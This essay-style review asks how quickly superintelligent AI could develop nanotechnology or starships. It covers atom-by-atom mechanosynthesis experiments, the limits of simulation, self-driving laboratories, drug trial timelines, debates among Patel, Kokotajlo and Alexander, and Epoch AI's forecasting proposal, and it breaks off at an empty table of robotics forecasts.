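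Images of single atoms can mislead the people who make them. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) review two decades of probe microscopy at the University of Nottingham in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*. Their images once showed bright lines exactly where they expected hydrogen bonds between molecules, but other researchers then reproduced such lines with a simple model in which the end of the probe shifts as it scans. Cowie and colleagues also rely partly on images to infer what they have built. They check those images against simulations and known structures, and have repeated each step dozens of times or more, so a basic mistake is unlikely. But CBN hopes to sell this technology, and the data behind the Blue experiments are not public, so it would be valuable for another laboratory to repeat the work.

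AI is starting to take over some of this slow work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory can manipulate individual molecules. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether AI control with error correction could extend atom-by-atom assembly to everyday-sized objects. No matter how well AI ran each microscope, that would take vast numbers of tools working at once.

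Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the leading theorists of diamond-like mechanosynthesis after Drexler, are among the researchers on the CBN experiments. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the experiments, traces them back to more than two decades of the pair's theoretical work. A comment by one reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong*, that the pair's research had eventually "petered out", is therefore out of date. The experiments have not produced an assembler, a machine that can build other machines from molecules. Chemists make the tool molecules using ordinary chemistry, and none of the tools can make another.

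### The limits of simulation

If computers could predict these reactions reliably, an AI could design a full set of tools before anyone built them. Reliable prediction is hard because electrons interact with one another. In some of the most accurate methods, the computing needed grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes 128 times as much. Faster methods need only 8 or 16 times as much but make larger errors. The head of another company working on Drexler's ideas says such methods predicted reaction sequences that then failed in the laboratory. He expects the work to take years even with AI, because researchers have few measurements of these reactions to correct their models with.

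The CBN experiments support part of this argument. When the chip pulls away from the tool, either of the two bonds at the ends of the carbon pair might break. Blue and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. The difference of 0.03 is smaller than the error of about 0.04 that chemists accept in a very accurate calculation, so they could not predict from it which bond would break. They had to run the experiment to learn that, on hydrogen-covered silicon, the tool's bond broke in more than 90% of attempts to place a single pair.

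A designer can also avoid reactions that are so finely balanced. Blue and colleagues expected a stronger bond inside the tool to favour removing silicon, and all 163 attempts succeeded. An AI could search for other reactions with a wide margin, where a rough calculation is good enough. People disagree about how many experiments a much smarter AI would need. On the present evidence, it could use simulation to reduce the number but would still need some.

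### Engineered organisms

*If Drexler Is Wrong* argues that the outcome hardly depends on whether Drexler's machines can work. If they can't, an AI could engineer organisms to build an industry, either alone or combined with ordinary machines. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, enough for the plans of many machines. The essay imagines a species that lives in colonies like ants and inherits the ability to build a nuclear power plant or a chip factory. If biology can't do this either, robot factories could still copy themselves, but more slowly.

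Engineered organisms have one clear advantage over Drexler's machines, which is that cells already work in warm water and copy themselves, so engineers would start with something that functions. At room temperature, heat constantly shakes molecules. One reader of the essay recalls that the book *Soft Machines* argues this shaking suits the flexible, self-assembling machinery of cells better than stiff mechanical arms. CBN avoids much of the shaking by working in extreme cold. AI can also predict how proteins fold far better than most people expected, which should help engineers design new ones.

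But storing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. A colony that built a chip factory would still have to purify silicon, heat furnaces and maintain a vacuum, and breeding quickly would not speed up those steps. Organisms could more plausibly supply plastics, fuel and perhaps some of the labour. That would help an industry grow, but the industry would still need metals and electronics from slower factories. The reader who favoured biology over Drexler's machines saw no obvious way for organisms to make the processors that AI runs on.

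## Can greater intelligence replace experiments and trial and error?

Chemists who build with single atoms still have to run experiments, because their calculations can't predict every reaction. Anyone designing a starship, human or AI, would have the same problem with alloys, engines and shields. On his podcast in April 2025, Patel discussed with Kokotajlo and Alexander how much of this experimental work a superintelligent AI could skip. In Kokotajlo and Alexander's scenario, AI invents microscopic machines soon after it has built a robot industry, and Patel was very skeptical of that part.

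He argued from the history of invention. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out the theory of heat that explains them, and the Wright brothers seem to have developed their aeroplane by experimenting. Inventors also depend on unrelated industries. Computer scientists had the main ideas for deep learning, the method behind today's AI, long before they could make it work well. The fast chips they needed came from companies that made them for video games.

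Kokotajlo agreed that AI would need experience of the physical world. In his scenario, existing companies and laboratories build what the AIs design, test it and report back. Other people have imagined an AI that works out a design by pure thought, emails it to a laboratory and has microscopic machines soon afterwards. Kokotajlo expected the process to go faster than today because there would be about a million AIs, thinking some 50 to 100 times as fast as people, and, most importantly, because they would learn more from each experiment than the best human scientist could. He estimated that the work would take about a year, but said it might take several years or less than one.

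Thinking speed alone would not shorten the wait for a result. During a one-month experiment, an AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do more than four years' worth of thinking. It could plan for every outcome it could imagine, but it would still have to wait for the experiment to end to learn which one had happened.

### Curing cancer in the 1960s

Patel then imagined a million superintelligences in the 1960s, told to cure cancer. Suppose the cure depends on a "virtual cell", a computer simulation of a living cell. The AIs would first need fast chips to run it. To make these, they would have to solve many problems in physics, chemistry and materials, build chip plants, and improve those plants generation by generation, which took people about 40 years. In effect, they would have to upgrade the whole economy before they could start on the cure.

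Alexander replied that there may be more than one way to cure cancer, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. This is a good answer to the example, because Patel assumed that the virtual cell was necessary, and nobody knows yet whether it is. In a 2025 test, five large AI models were no better than simple linear formulas at predicting how cells respond to changes, according to Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *AI in pharma the wrong half is winning*. Today's AIs would also start with the chips that the AIs of the 1960s lacked.

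The example still shows how one missing tool can delay everything that depends on it. Such a gap is harder to work around for a starship than for a disease, because every starship design needs an engine or launcher far more capable than any in use.

Alexander's other answer was that robots could run the experiments. He asked Patel whether anything would still hold progress back if a million new robots and perhaps 10,000 new automated biology laboratories were built every month. Patel found it hard to say. He compared the question to the emperor Constantine deciding that Rome should have an industrial revolution. Even if Constantine knew that he needed machines, he would have no idea what to do next.

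### Rome, China and SpaceX

Kokotajlo liked the Roman comparison and used it to ask how much general knowledge could speed up progress. The Industrial Revolution came about 2,000 years after ancient Rome. If people from today went back to Rome with a general picture of it but no practical skills, he thought they might bring it about in 200 years (ten times as fast) or 20 (a hundred times as fast), but he did not know which.

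Patel would rather send those people than a superintelligence that knew nothing of later history. He thought that knowing steam engines come first and railways follow is worth more than being clever. Kokotajlo would send the superintelligence, because he thought it could work out that burning fuel might drive a machine and would need less practice to learn how to build one. An AI expanding today's industry would have both advantages, because it could see working mines, factories and power stations, but it would have no working starship to learn from.

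Alexander offered two cases of unexpectedly fast progress. He said few people in 2000 would have believed that a company with limited resources could move two to five times as fast as NASA, but SpaceX did. China went from a failing communist economy to advanced biology research in a few decades. Patel thought both cases supported his side. He argued that China could copy Western technology, whereas AI has nobody to copy microscopic machines from. SpaceX needed two decades of experiments, with many strange failures, to get from a small rocket to a very large one, and it could build on rocketry from the 1960s and earlier.

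China is a fair comparison for the early steps of the dependency chain, because AI would mostly be copying what people already do. Patel's objection applies to the later steps. SpaceX is evidence for both men's views, because it shows that good management can make even human engineers several times as fast, but that developing a large rocket can still take 20 years after that speedup.

They also disagreed about luck. Patel said that the inventors of the steam engine were trying things and had no plan for an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo replied that if luck mattered most, the companies that ran the most experiments would win. In AI, small companies with a clear goal and excellent researchers have repeatedly beaten much larger ones. This is good evidence that luck isn't what matters most in AI research, where an experiment is a computer program, but it is weaker evidence about rockets.

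Alexander added that intelligent, well-equipped people have more lucky accidents. For example, Ozempic, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, came from research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. He said an AI with good judgement might catalogue every biological molecule in the world instead of waiting for such an accident. Someone would still have to collect and measure the molecules.

Kokotajlo was much more confident about robots than about later inventions, and he did not defend a firm date for those. He said he would be fine with microscopic machines taking another 100 years, because his main worry, an AI that no longer needs people, depends only on the robot economy.

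### Tools that improve tools

Other skeptics had already made a more general version of Patel's argument. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, points out that to improve technology, engineers always use computers, instruments, machine tools and materials from the rest of the economy, as well as their own intelligence. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip-maker Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself. Intel's large teams of people and computers design faster chips, which are then used in computers that help design the next ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger.

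Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. To get more, they would have to improve the whole economy. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

Intel is a good example of a feedback loop without runaway growth, but a weak test of what AI could do. The computers in the loop improved enormously, while the engineers thought no faster than before and the plants still took years to build. If AI did the engineers' work, it would speed up another large part of the loop, though not the construction. Vinding's question about the economy can also be answered better now than when he wrote. Binder's tables suggest that factories and power stations could double every year or two if robots did all the work, so a shortage of hardware or energy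 need not keep growth at today's pace.

Vinding also argues that clever design can't improve most machines much, because they already run at 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 15% could double its efficiency fewer than three times, and one at 40% only once. This does limit efficiency gains, but engineers can also make machines lighter, cheaper and quicker to build, as Binder did with his plastic solar panel.

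The essayist Gwern quotes a later mathematical argument by Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam's argument is about how intelligent AI could become, but if machines followed a similar rule, each stage on the way to a starship would take more work than the one before.

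### Eight stages of five years

Suppose a technology needs eight successive stages, and people would take five years over each. That makes 40 years, the same time as in Patel's chip-making example. Suppose also that 60% of each stage is thought and 40% is physical work, such as building equipment, running tests and waiting for results. If AI makes the thought a times as fast and the physical work b times as fast, then

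total time = 8 × (3/a + 2/b) years.

With thought 100 times as fast and physical work twice as fast, the total is

8 × (0.03 + 1) = 8.2 years.

With physical work ten times as fast, it is

8 × (0.03 + 0.2) = 1.8 years.

| Speed of thought | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2 times as fast | Physical work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 18.4 years | 10.4 years | 4.0 years |
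| 100 times | 16.2 years | 8.2 years | 1.8 years |
| A million times | 16.0 years | 8.0 years | 1.6 years |

Once thought is 100 times as fast, making it a million times as fast saves only about three more months. The remaining time depends almost entirely on the speed of physical work. If AIs think 50 times as fast as people, physical work would have to go about 31 times as fast to fit all eight stages into Kokotajlo's one year. If AI only matched SpaceX's advantage over NASA in both thought and physical work, the stages would take 8 to 20 years instead of 40.

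A single stage that doesn't speed up can also double the total time. If physical work went ten times as fast in seven of the eight stages but no faster in the other, the total would be 3.6 years instead of 1.8.

This seems to favour the skeptic, but intelligence affects the physical work too. The time that testing takes is roughly

number of successive rounds × length of each round.

Two years of physical work might consist of 24 monthly rounds of building, testing and redesigning. If an AI needed a fifth as many rounds and robots completed each in half the time, the work would take 2.4 months, a tenth as long. So Kokotajlo's claim that AI would learn more from each experiment matters much more than his claim about its thinking speed.

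Alexander suggested that simulation could similarly reduce the need for physical tests. If people now develop technology with half simulation and half testing, he told Patel, AI might quickly reach 90% simulation and 10% testing. That would mean a fifth as many physical tests for the same total amount of simulation and testing. He was describing very fast progress, and he gave only about a 20% chance that things would move as fast as the scenario.

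### Where thinking is enough

Theory can replace some trial and error. People without it had to learn from rope bridges that broke, but an engineer who knows the strength of the rope can calculate whether a bridge will carry a hundred people and build it correctly the first time.

Mathematics needs no physical work, so the second term in the eight-stage formula would be zero, and faster and better thinking would bring its full benefit. In 2026, AI proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and a computer can check every step of such a proof. These results show that AI can now find ideas that excellent researchers had missed, which is an important part of invention, but they don't show how many physical tests AI would need.

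This success carries over best to problems where people know the exact rules and can easily check an answer. Software meets both conditions, and spacecraft orbits and much of chip layout come close. Predicting how long a new bearing will last does not, because nobody can calculate that reliably from the design.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, falls in between. It can predict a shape without a new experiment, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. In the biotech newsletter Timmerman Report, someone who helped write the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* calls AlphaFold magnificent, but says that predicting protein shapes was unusually well suited to AI, and that there is much poorer information about most of the problems that decide whether a drug helps a patient.

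### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. These laboratories provide some of the best evidence on how much AI can reduce the number and length of experiments.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments are saved by software that chooses which ones to run. Other methods needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the software to reach a target, with a range of 1.3 to 100 times. But most studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random, which a competent chemist would not do.

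The software's lead over people was smaller. In a simple search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder test, 50 chemists and the software tried to improve the yield of a reaction that depended on ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

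The software relied on statistics and could not reason about the reaction as the chemists did. An AI with the chemists' knowledge and the software's thoroughness would probably beat both, so these results are not an upper limit. But some searches are hard for any method. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the software needed more experiments when good results occurred only in a very narrow range of conditions, because most experiments gave little information about where to look.

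Robots also run experiments faster. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a chemist working by hand rarely completes more than about ten organic reactions a day, while one robotic system can start up to 1,000 biology experiments a day and another can make 6,048 thin films. Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد العلماء على التواصل مع الروبوتات* reports that robots at an American national laboratory allow 5 to 10 times as many experiments as people could do by hand. Preparing a robot for a new experiment there could take a scientist and an engineer weeks, so the laboratory built an AI system that turns the scientist's goals into instructions for the robot.

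Running more experiments a day doesn't always finish the work sooner, since some have to wait for the results of others. A laboratory called PoLARIS shortened that wait by carrying out reactions in tiny flowing droplets and measuring the products automatically. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026). Engines and furnaces are harder to test at such a small scale.

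The most impressive speedup was in the search for a catalyst to make propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that a self-driving laboratory found a record-breaking catalyst in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. That is 12 times as fast, slightly better than the tenfold gain in the eight-stage calculation. However, the comparison relies on an estimate, and human experts guided the software during the search. Discovery is also only part of a stage, because a company would still have to produce the catalyst in bulk and find out how long it lasts.

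*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that most self-driving laboratories look for the best way to reach a goal that people have set. But researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models to a robot scientist called Eve, which can now identify questions about yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results, according to Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026).

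Experimental results can also mislead. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab became famous in 2023 for reportedly making 43 new materials. *Nature* later published a correction, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says the work should no longer count as a settled discovery, although A-Lab did make compounds it had aimed for. Much more intelligent AI might have interpreted the measurements better, but it would still have needed measurements good enough to tell a new compound from a known one.

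AI can already propose new materials faster than laboratories can test them, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani discussed this growing gap in the journal Science in August 2026. More robotic laboratories would help close it, as Alexander expects. Carnegie Mellon University has built one with more than 80 major instruments, where mobile robots carry samples between stations. But equipment still fails, and *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes people doing the repairs.

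### Ten years to test a drug

AI has sped up the early part of drug development, but the rest is still slow. The company Insilico took 12 to 18 months to take each of 22 drug candidates from the start of a project until it was ready for safety tests, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. That usually takes two and a half to four years.

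Tests on people are much harder to shorten. A Phase 1 trial, which checks safety, takes several months. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, takes up to two years. Phase 3, which compares the drug with other treatments in up to 3,000 patients, takes one to four years, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Developing a drug takes about ten years, and regulators deliberately slow the process to make sure drugs are safe and effective, as Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) explains. If AI saves two years at the start and changes nothing else, the whole process is only 1.25 times as fast.

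AI could also save time by choosing drugs that are more likely to work, so companies run fewer failed trials. The evidence is promising but thin. About 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. At those rates, a company would need on average 2.2 Phase 2 trials for each success, instead of 3.4. BioSpace notes that an earlier count, which put the AI companies at 40%, covered only ten completed trials across all phases.

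The best single result so far is Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that AI chose both the drug's target in the body and its molecule, and that going from target to drug candidate took 18 months. According to Diving into Genetics and Genomics, in a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air by the end, while those on a placebo could breathe out 62 millilitres less. The company now needs larger trials to confirm this.

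AI has had much less effect on medicine than on the search for molecules. By October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI, although a decision on one disputed candidate was due in early 2027. The review that discussed AlphaFold calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", as Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. They add that AI-designed drugs still fail at the same point as others, when companies try to prove that the drugs work in large and varied groups of patients. Santoro (2026) argues that finding molecules was never the part of making a medicine that was expensive and prone to failure.

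Some companies now use AI to simulate drug trials before they run them. A Novartis drug for a rare muscle disease recently missed its goal in a late-stage trial, after the company had expected it to sell $5 billion a year at its peak, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Even an imperfect simulation could prevent some of these failures. But to replace the trial itself, a simulation would have to predict effects in the human body that researchers don't yet understand.

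These drugs came from AI systems far weaker than the one in the dispute, so they are weak evidence of how well a superintelligence would choose molecules. They are better evidence of how long testing takes, because even a perfect drug would need at least a year of testing if doctors wanted to know its effects on patients after a year.

Machines such as robots and rockets should be much quicker to test than medicines. Engineers can run hundreds of engines at once, push them until they break and take them apart the same day, with no patients to protect. But a starship's engine and electronics might have to work for decades without a replacement. Engineers can use heat, radiation and heavy loads to wear parts out sooner, but they have to know that the parts would fail in the same way on a real voyage. For a new material, they could learn that only by testing some parts slowly as well.

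## Why does the argument end in claims about unknown technology?

Nobody has tested the materials or engines that a starship would need, so arguments about the last steps of the dependency chain soon turn to unknown technology. Typically, a skeptic says that the lining of a fusion engine might take ten years to test. The believer replies that a much smarter AI would find a faster test, or an engine that needs no lining. The skeptic says that the other engine would have its own problems, and the believer says that the AI would solve those too. Neither can say what the other engine is or what its problems would be, because only a smarter mind could think of it and nobody has tried to build it.

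More facts about factories and robots would not settle this. The believer is arguing that:

1. People have not found a quick way past this obstacle.
2. The AI would be much smarter than people.
3. A quick way exists, and a mind that much smarter would soon find it.

So the obstacle would not delay the AI for long. The skeptic is arguing that:

1. Large engineering projects have always met obstacles that nobody foresaw.
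2. A starship would be a very large engineering project.
3. Its unforeseen obstacles would take decades to overcome, even for a much smarter AI.

So the starship would take decades.

Both arguments depend almost entirely on their third premise. Greater intelligence makes the AI more likely to find a quick way if there is one, but it can't create one that physics doesn't allow. The skeptic's first two premises show only that there would be some delay, which could be two months or twenty years. Since neither person can name what they are relying on, both turn to indirect evidence.

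### What happened to earlier forecasts

Believers point out that people have often dismissed technologies that later worked. Skeptics answer that forecasts of new technology usually come true late, if at all. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who tracked down many old predictions, supports both. According to the post, educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists were far more accurate about feasibility but often too optimistic about dates. These are the impressions of one reader, who also asks for a systematic study.

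If the impressions are right, they support the believer's view that someone could build a starship, but also the skeptic's view that it would take longer than the believer expects. However, the forecasts that expected technology too soon were about what people would do, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that thinks faster and learns more from each experiment.

The blogger Luu scored the predictions of futurists from a list on Wikipedia and judged only 7% of Ray Kurzweil's to be right, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% on the same list, so the results depend heavily on who does the scoring.

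Luu also checked the physicist Gerard O'Neill, whose forecasts are the most relevant to starships. In the early 1980s O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010 and interstellar probes by 2025. He also gave an early version of the believer's argument, saying that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the petrol engine, because steam would have worked too. Luu objects that O'Neill never gave a convincing reason to think his own forecasts were like that. The same objection applies to believers today. O'Neill could name steam as another way to power a car, so a believer who expects an AI to find some engine for a starship should be able to name a few candidates and show that one of them would probably work.

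In Luu's study, the most accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the least accurate applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judged futurists more favorably after commissioning a check of forecasts made by three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%. These scores are open to dispute. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would arrive much sooner than fifty years later, and the first person orbited the Earth in 1961, but one reader noticed that the scorers had marked this forecast as wrong.

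Recent forecasts for humanoid robots were too low, the opposite of O'Neill's mistake. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) predicted that manufacturers would ship 1,000 in 2025. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) expected annual shipments to pass 10,000 by 2027. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Lee's intuition that "these things always take longer than you think they will" was therefore wrong about the number of robots, though most of those robots still do little useful work.

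### Chess, flies and birds

Believers sometimes compare the skeptic to a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster. The beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. They argue that the AI would likewise find a way around an obstacle, even though nobody can say what that way would be.

This is a fair answer to a skeptic who demands to know the exact method in advance. But the beginner can be confident that the grandmaster will win because people have watched strong players beat weak ones in countless games, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence design an engine. A grandmaster also can't win from every position, since a player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone. And a beginner can set some limits without predicting a single move. For example, a pawn that hasn't moved yet needs at least five moves to become a queen, whoever is playing.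 The same kind of limit applies to a starship, which needs 42 years to reach the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light.

Another common argument is that evolution has already produced machines that copy themselves in days, such as fruit flies. Epoch AI accepts flies as proof that physical things can double that fast, but considers them weak evidence about AI. It warns of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. Evolution also took billions of years to produce a fly, and nobody knows how much of that process an intelligent designer could skip.

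In his conversation with Cotra, Lee compared robots with aeroplanes. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks the human body may have similar advantages, because a cut finger heals itself and factories have no steel or plastic equivalent of that healing. He expects that enough smart AIs would probably find a solution, but thinks it might take decades to develop.

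A believer could use the same example. Nobody ever built a good mechanical bird, but engineers got round that by building aeroplanes, which carry passengers across oceans. Whether such a substitute is good enough depends on the job. A robot factory doesn't need hands that heal if other robots can replace damaged hands, but a ship that has to run for decades without spare parts might need them.

### The burden of proof

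When the comparisons run out, each side tends to put the burden of proof on the other. Believers say that no law of physics forbids a fast starship, so skeptics must show what would prevent one, while skeptics want believers to produce a complete design because nobody has one.

A court needs a burden of proof because it has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, whereas a forecaster can give a probability that is neither very high nor very low. No known law of physics rules out a fast starship, so its probability is above zero, but it could still be small. No one has a design for one, which is a good reason not to be confident that one will fly soon, but a weak reason to rule it out for the next fifty years.

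A confident forecast needs evidence in either direction. Lee's estimate of a less than 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years needs support as much as Cotra's estimate of a more than 50% chance within 10. How to act on a forecast is a separate question. A government might reasonably prepare for a 5% chance of a dangerous robot economy, even though no bank would lend money on the same chance of a profitable one.

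### Why unknown obstacles and shortcuts don't cancel

A forecaster can't ignore unknown obstacles and unknown shortcuts, even if they are equally likely.

Suppose a ship needs three new parts, and engineers expect to spend four years on each, working on all three at once. Each part has an even chance of meeting an obstacle, which makes it take six years, or of finding a shortcut, which makes it take two. The average for each part is still four years. But the ship has to wait for its slowest part, and all three are quick only one time in eight. On average, the ship is ready after

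(1/8) × 2 + (7/8) × 6 = 5.5 years.

Now suppose the ship needs only one new part, and engineers try three independent ways of making it at once. They can use whichever works first, so the average wait is

(7/8) × 2 + (1/8) × 6 = 2.5 years.

The same uncertainty adds a year and a half to a project that needs everything to work, but saves the same amount if only one of several things has to work. With three parts and three ways of making each, the project takes about 3.3 years on average. A large population of AIs could try many more routes at once than people can. This favours the believer if there is enough equipment to try them all and the routes don't all depend on the same missing material.

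Obstacles can also change a schedule more than shortcuts can. A shortcut could save at most ten years from a ten-year plan, but an obstacle could add forty. The economist Albert Hirschman argued, from eleven projects, that planners who underestimate the difficulties usually overcome them through ingenuity they also failed to foresee. In a much larger sample of projects, this was rare, and over-optimistic planners usually got higher costs and smaller benefits than they expected. Those planners were human, and a better forecaster might avoid some of their mistakes. An AI would also search for shortcuts deliberately and could abandon a blocked route early, so it should find more shortcuts and meet fewer obstacles than it would by chance.

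### Exploratory engineering

Engineers can reduce the unknowns by working out a design before anyone can build it. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* calls this exploratory engineering, in which a design leads to an understanding of what future factories could make, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg's interstellar probe is an example.

Epoch AI gives two cases where this worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. At speeds far below that of light, the rocket formula for Armstrong and Sandberg's probe reduces, for exhaust speed u and a change in speed v, to

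starting mass / final mass = exp(v/u).

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, ignoring air resistance and the fuel spent fighting gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start about 12 times heavier than it finishes. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is generously put at 1 kilometre per second, it would have to start about 73,000 times heavier. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuels might work and gunpowder would not, decades before anyone had built a suitable engine.

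Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites that would stay at fixed points in the sky above the equator about 19 years before the first one was launched. He suggested using three, which together could relay radio, television and telephone calls almost everywhere on Earth.

Critics call exploratory engineering "armchair speculation", according to the encyclopedia site doc.surf, because nobody can test the finished device. This is a weakness, though people can often test parts of a design. Tsiolkovsky's contemporaries could have measured the exhaust speed of burning hydrogen without building a spacecraft. Rocket flight and radio relays depended on a few simple laws that people already understood, but a self-copying factory depends on thousands of materials and processes, so a calculation could leave out many more things.

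Epoch AI admits that it selected its two successes and that the record might look far worse if the failures were visible. Airships are one failure, according to a reader of *Futurism's Track Record*. People had the idea in the late 17th century and flew a prototype in the mid-19th. Many writers expected airships to capture cities and sink navies. Airships did fly, as forecasters had predicted, but their frames were weak and the wind pushed them about, so they were useless for those jobs.

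O'Neill's space colonies were not built by the date he predicted, but they may still be possible. Drexler's molecular machines have neither succeeded nor clearly failed, more than thirty years after his book. These cases suggest that exploratory engineering is much more useful for finding out whether something could work than for predicting when someone will build it, and the dispute over AI is mostly about timing.

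### Epoch AI's three steps

In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed adding the missing question of time. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho wrote the proposal, and its views are theirs rather than the whole organisation's, as Epoch AI's newsletter notes. They want researchers to take three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
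2. State what the AI can do. Each AI might, for instance, be able to replace a person who works remotely, and need one H100, a widely used AI chip, to run. Researchers should also say how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers would then change the assumptions and see how much the answer changed. If making the AIs think ten times as fast saved a month, while building ten times as many test stands saved eight years, believers and skeptics would know to focus their debate on test stands. The eight-stage calculation works this way, but both its numbers and the technology it describes are invented.

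Epoch AI argues that economists' forecasts don't replace this work, since they mostly cover economic output and may reveal little about any particular technology. If AI made the world economy a hundred times as large, that figure alone wouldn't show whether people had reached the stars. Binder's work on solar power is the only public study the proposal names that combines a detailed design with explicit assumptions about AI.

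Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. Epoch AI responds by citing Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, and says that the record of futurists "really doesn't look so bad". Luu's scores make that defence doubtful. Epoch AI's better argument is that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will exist. But the third step requires estimating a time, so part of the difficulty remains.

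Some entries in a starship estimate would still be guesses, because nobody knows how many rounds of testing a fusion engine needs. But each guess would be visible and separate from the others. If one person thought an engine needed 200 rounds and another thought it needed 20, they could compare their guesses with the number of rounds earlier engines took.

### A limit from human-level AI

The hardest objection is that nobody can model a mind much smarter than their own. Epoch AI's answer is to model a weaker one. Suppose there were a billion AIs, each at least as good as the best human experts at nearly every mental task. If researchers could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could do it too. In symbols,

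time for smarter AI ≤ time for human-level AI.

Binder's growth rates assume AI that does ordinary human work with existing methods, so they don't depend on guesses about what a smarter AI would think of. Any better ideas it had would only shorten the doubling time.

But the comparison is fair only if the smarter AIs have as many copies, laboratories and robots as AIs that match human experts, and as much freedom to use them. If each smarter AI needed a hundred times as much computing, there might be only ten million of them instead of a billion. Governments might also restrict a superintelligence more tightly.

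The limit is also only a maximum. If human-level AIs would need 40 years to build a starship, a superintelligence might still need only five. Epoch AI thinks such a result would still be useful, because it would lead people to ask which extra ability could save the other 35 years. A minimum time has to come from physical work that nobody can shorten, such as certain tests. If that work took at least six years, the two sides would be arguing about a range of six to 40 years, and about specific tests.

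### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Near the end of their conversation, Cotra and Lee said what they would look for over the next two or three years. Lee treats humanoid robots as an early warning sign. If the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even mediocre ones, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines were doing most of each job and that people would remain essential for the rest.

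Cotra would count specialised machines too. She wants to know how automated chip plants and power stations are today, and expects machines to take over more of their tasks each year. If they didn't, she would think progress was slower than she expected. She would also lengthen her forecast for robots if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. She would like to see a graph of robot hands' quality over time, and to know whether $100 million would buy an excellent one. If it would, good hands are rare because they aren't profitable yet, not because nobody knows how to make them.

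Lee's signal may already be appearing. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, shipments would double about every 13 months. But Lee would also want the robots to be cheap and easy to repair, and shipment numbers don't measure how easy they are to repair.

Denain and Rivière worked with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, to release a series of forecasting questions about robots. The table shows some of Metaculus's robotics forecasts as of 5 December 2026.

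| Question | Forecast | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
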